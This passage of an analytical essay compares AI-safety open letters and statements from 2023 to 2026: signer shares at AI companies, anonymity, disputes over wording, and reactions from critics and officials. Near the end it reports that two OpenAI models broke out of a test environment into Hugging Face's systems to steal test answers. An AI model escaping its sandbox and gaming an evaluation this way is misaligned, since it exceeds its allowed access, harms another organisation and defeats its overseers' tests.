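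Anonymous signatures can still help bring in others. An employee who would sign once 50 colleagues had done so can count the anonymous ones. But she can't talk to them, as Jan Kulveit had wanted academics to be able to do with signatories of the 2023 list. Some readers may also trust anonymous signatures less, since they have to rely on the organisers' checks.

Restricting the letter to employees also let readers estimate roughly how many people could have signed, which the Center's list did not. The researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quoted, divided the number of signers at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn.

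| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who signed | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Signers | 546 | 350 | 199 |
| Headcount | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 |

The Google figure is probably too high, because the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at its cloud business. All three shares are small, but many employees may not have heard about the letter in time, and far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's share may be the largest because its chief executive signed or because the company attracts people who worry about AI.

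The organisers also kept the letter fairly quiet. More than a thousand people knew about it, but Bloomberg didn't report that it was circulating until the day of its release. If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking the text, as in the earlier example, the chance of 1,134 people keeping the secret would be about 0.3%. The real risk per person must therefore have been much lower, at least among employees who supported the letter.

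Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Jason Wolfe had all signed by name in July. Coxon's resignation prompted several colleagues to speak in September, and Hubinger and Wolfe spoke up after him. Signing may have made it easier for them to say more later, but it is just as likely that the most worried people both signed and spoke up.

### Too soft, too late or too convenient

Nate Soares was glad the letter existed but thought it played down the danger. He objected to its opening claim that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately.

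Soares also thought that signers and readers could understand "emerging risks" differently. A signer might have been thinking of machines that replace humanity, while a politician might think of AI models that hack other companies. He would have preferred to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He thought a stronger statement would have had fewer signers, and only a weaker one could have had more. Nobody can check that without trying other versions, but he had no reason to flatter the text, since he would have preferred a stronger one.

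One reader doubted that the letter would achieve anything. He argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government that did not want to give international bodies control over important technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because they give officials cover to act on subjects they know little about.

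Other critics accused the signers of wanting regulation that would protect their companies, or of exaggerating what their products could do. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the text, and that he believed all the signers he knew were sincere. Because he knows them, his account is some evidence of their motives, but it doesn't cover the executives he doesn't know.

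O'Callahan also disagreed with people who thought cooperation with China was impossible. He argued that controlling AI was as much in the Chinese government's interest as anyone else's, although both sides would need ways to verify an agreement. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped.

In September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that reused the letter's title. He went further than the letter by arguing that companies should slow down now. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said he supported companies that chose to slow down but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He objected to suspending antitrust law to let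 them "form a cartel".

Sacks argued that a company could profit from slowing down alone, because customers prefer reliable models and a company whose AI caused a serious cyberattack could face enormous legal claims. If he is right, the companies need less help from governments than the July signers thought. But a company can sell reliable products and still race to build more powerful models that it keeps to itself, and competition would push it to do so.

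### Organisations instead of people

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) took almost the opposite approach to the Center's 2023 statement. Its organisers published a set of principles rather than a single sentence on 4 March 2026, and they sought endorsements from organisations as well as individuals. The declaration displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute and Evitable, the nonprofit that David Krueger founded.

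A longer text suits this kind of coalition better. A union might join because of a principle about work, and a church group because of one about children, even if neither cares much about the other's principle. Organisations also have staff who can read a long text and negotiate changes to it.

An organisation's endorsement protects members who have not signed anything themselves. A teacher who worries about AI can point out that her union shares her concern. But unlike a list of names, the endorsement does not show which of her colleagues agree, because an organisation can endorse a text that many of its members have never read. None of the leading AI companies is among the 42, so the declaration would have been little help to a nervous researcher at one of them.

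### The Center accuses a former signer's company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published another short statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

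Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center based part of its case on a February change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. According to the Center, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The signers disagreed about AI far more than the 2023 signers had. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything". People could sign whether they thought Anthropic was creating a terrible danger or using talk of danger to gain power.

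In 2023 the Center avoided blaming anyone, which allowed the heads of the AI companies to sign. This time it blamed one company by name and attracted people who might never have signed a warning about extinction. McKibben and Krueger were among the supporters of both efforts. An Anthropic employee who agreed with the criticism would have had to sign by name, because the online form requires a name.

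*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 names on the list by the evening after publication, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anthropic's record-breaking share sale made news worldwide that week, so some people may have signed because they were already reading about the company.

### Why the lists are hard to compare

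The chief executives of the leading companies signed a text that made no specific demands of their companies, and Amodei also signed one that called on the government to prepare. None of them signed a call to prohibit what they were building or an attack on one of their companies. This is unsurprising, but it suggests that the kind of demand matters more than its length, since the 27-word request in *Pacing the Frontier* and the 30 words of the Statement on Superintelligence are almost equally short.

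The number of signatures is much less informative. The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign, so its 65,000 signatures can't show that a ban was more popular among experts than the Center's 22-word statement. The organisers also had different contacts and reputations, and some people who disliked the pause letter may have ignored anything else from the Institute.

Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reported that the incident had caused widespread alarm inside the AI companies. It may also have led employees to sign in July. They might have signed a stronger text that week, or refused the same text a year earlier.

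It is also unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter because so many of their senior staff had signed it, or whether the staff signed because they expected their employers to approve. The organisers of a future employee letter could at least test the effect of anonymity by offering it to a random half of the people they invite.

Amodei's record avoids some of these problems. He signed in 2023, did not sign in 2025, and signed again in 2026. If he had simply become more worried as AI improved, he should have been more willing to sign in 2025 than in 2023. The prohibition better explains why he did not, though his company also had much more to lose by 2025.
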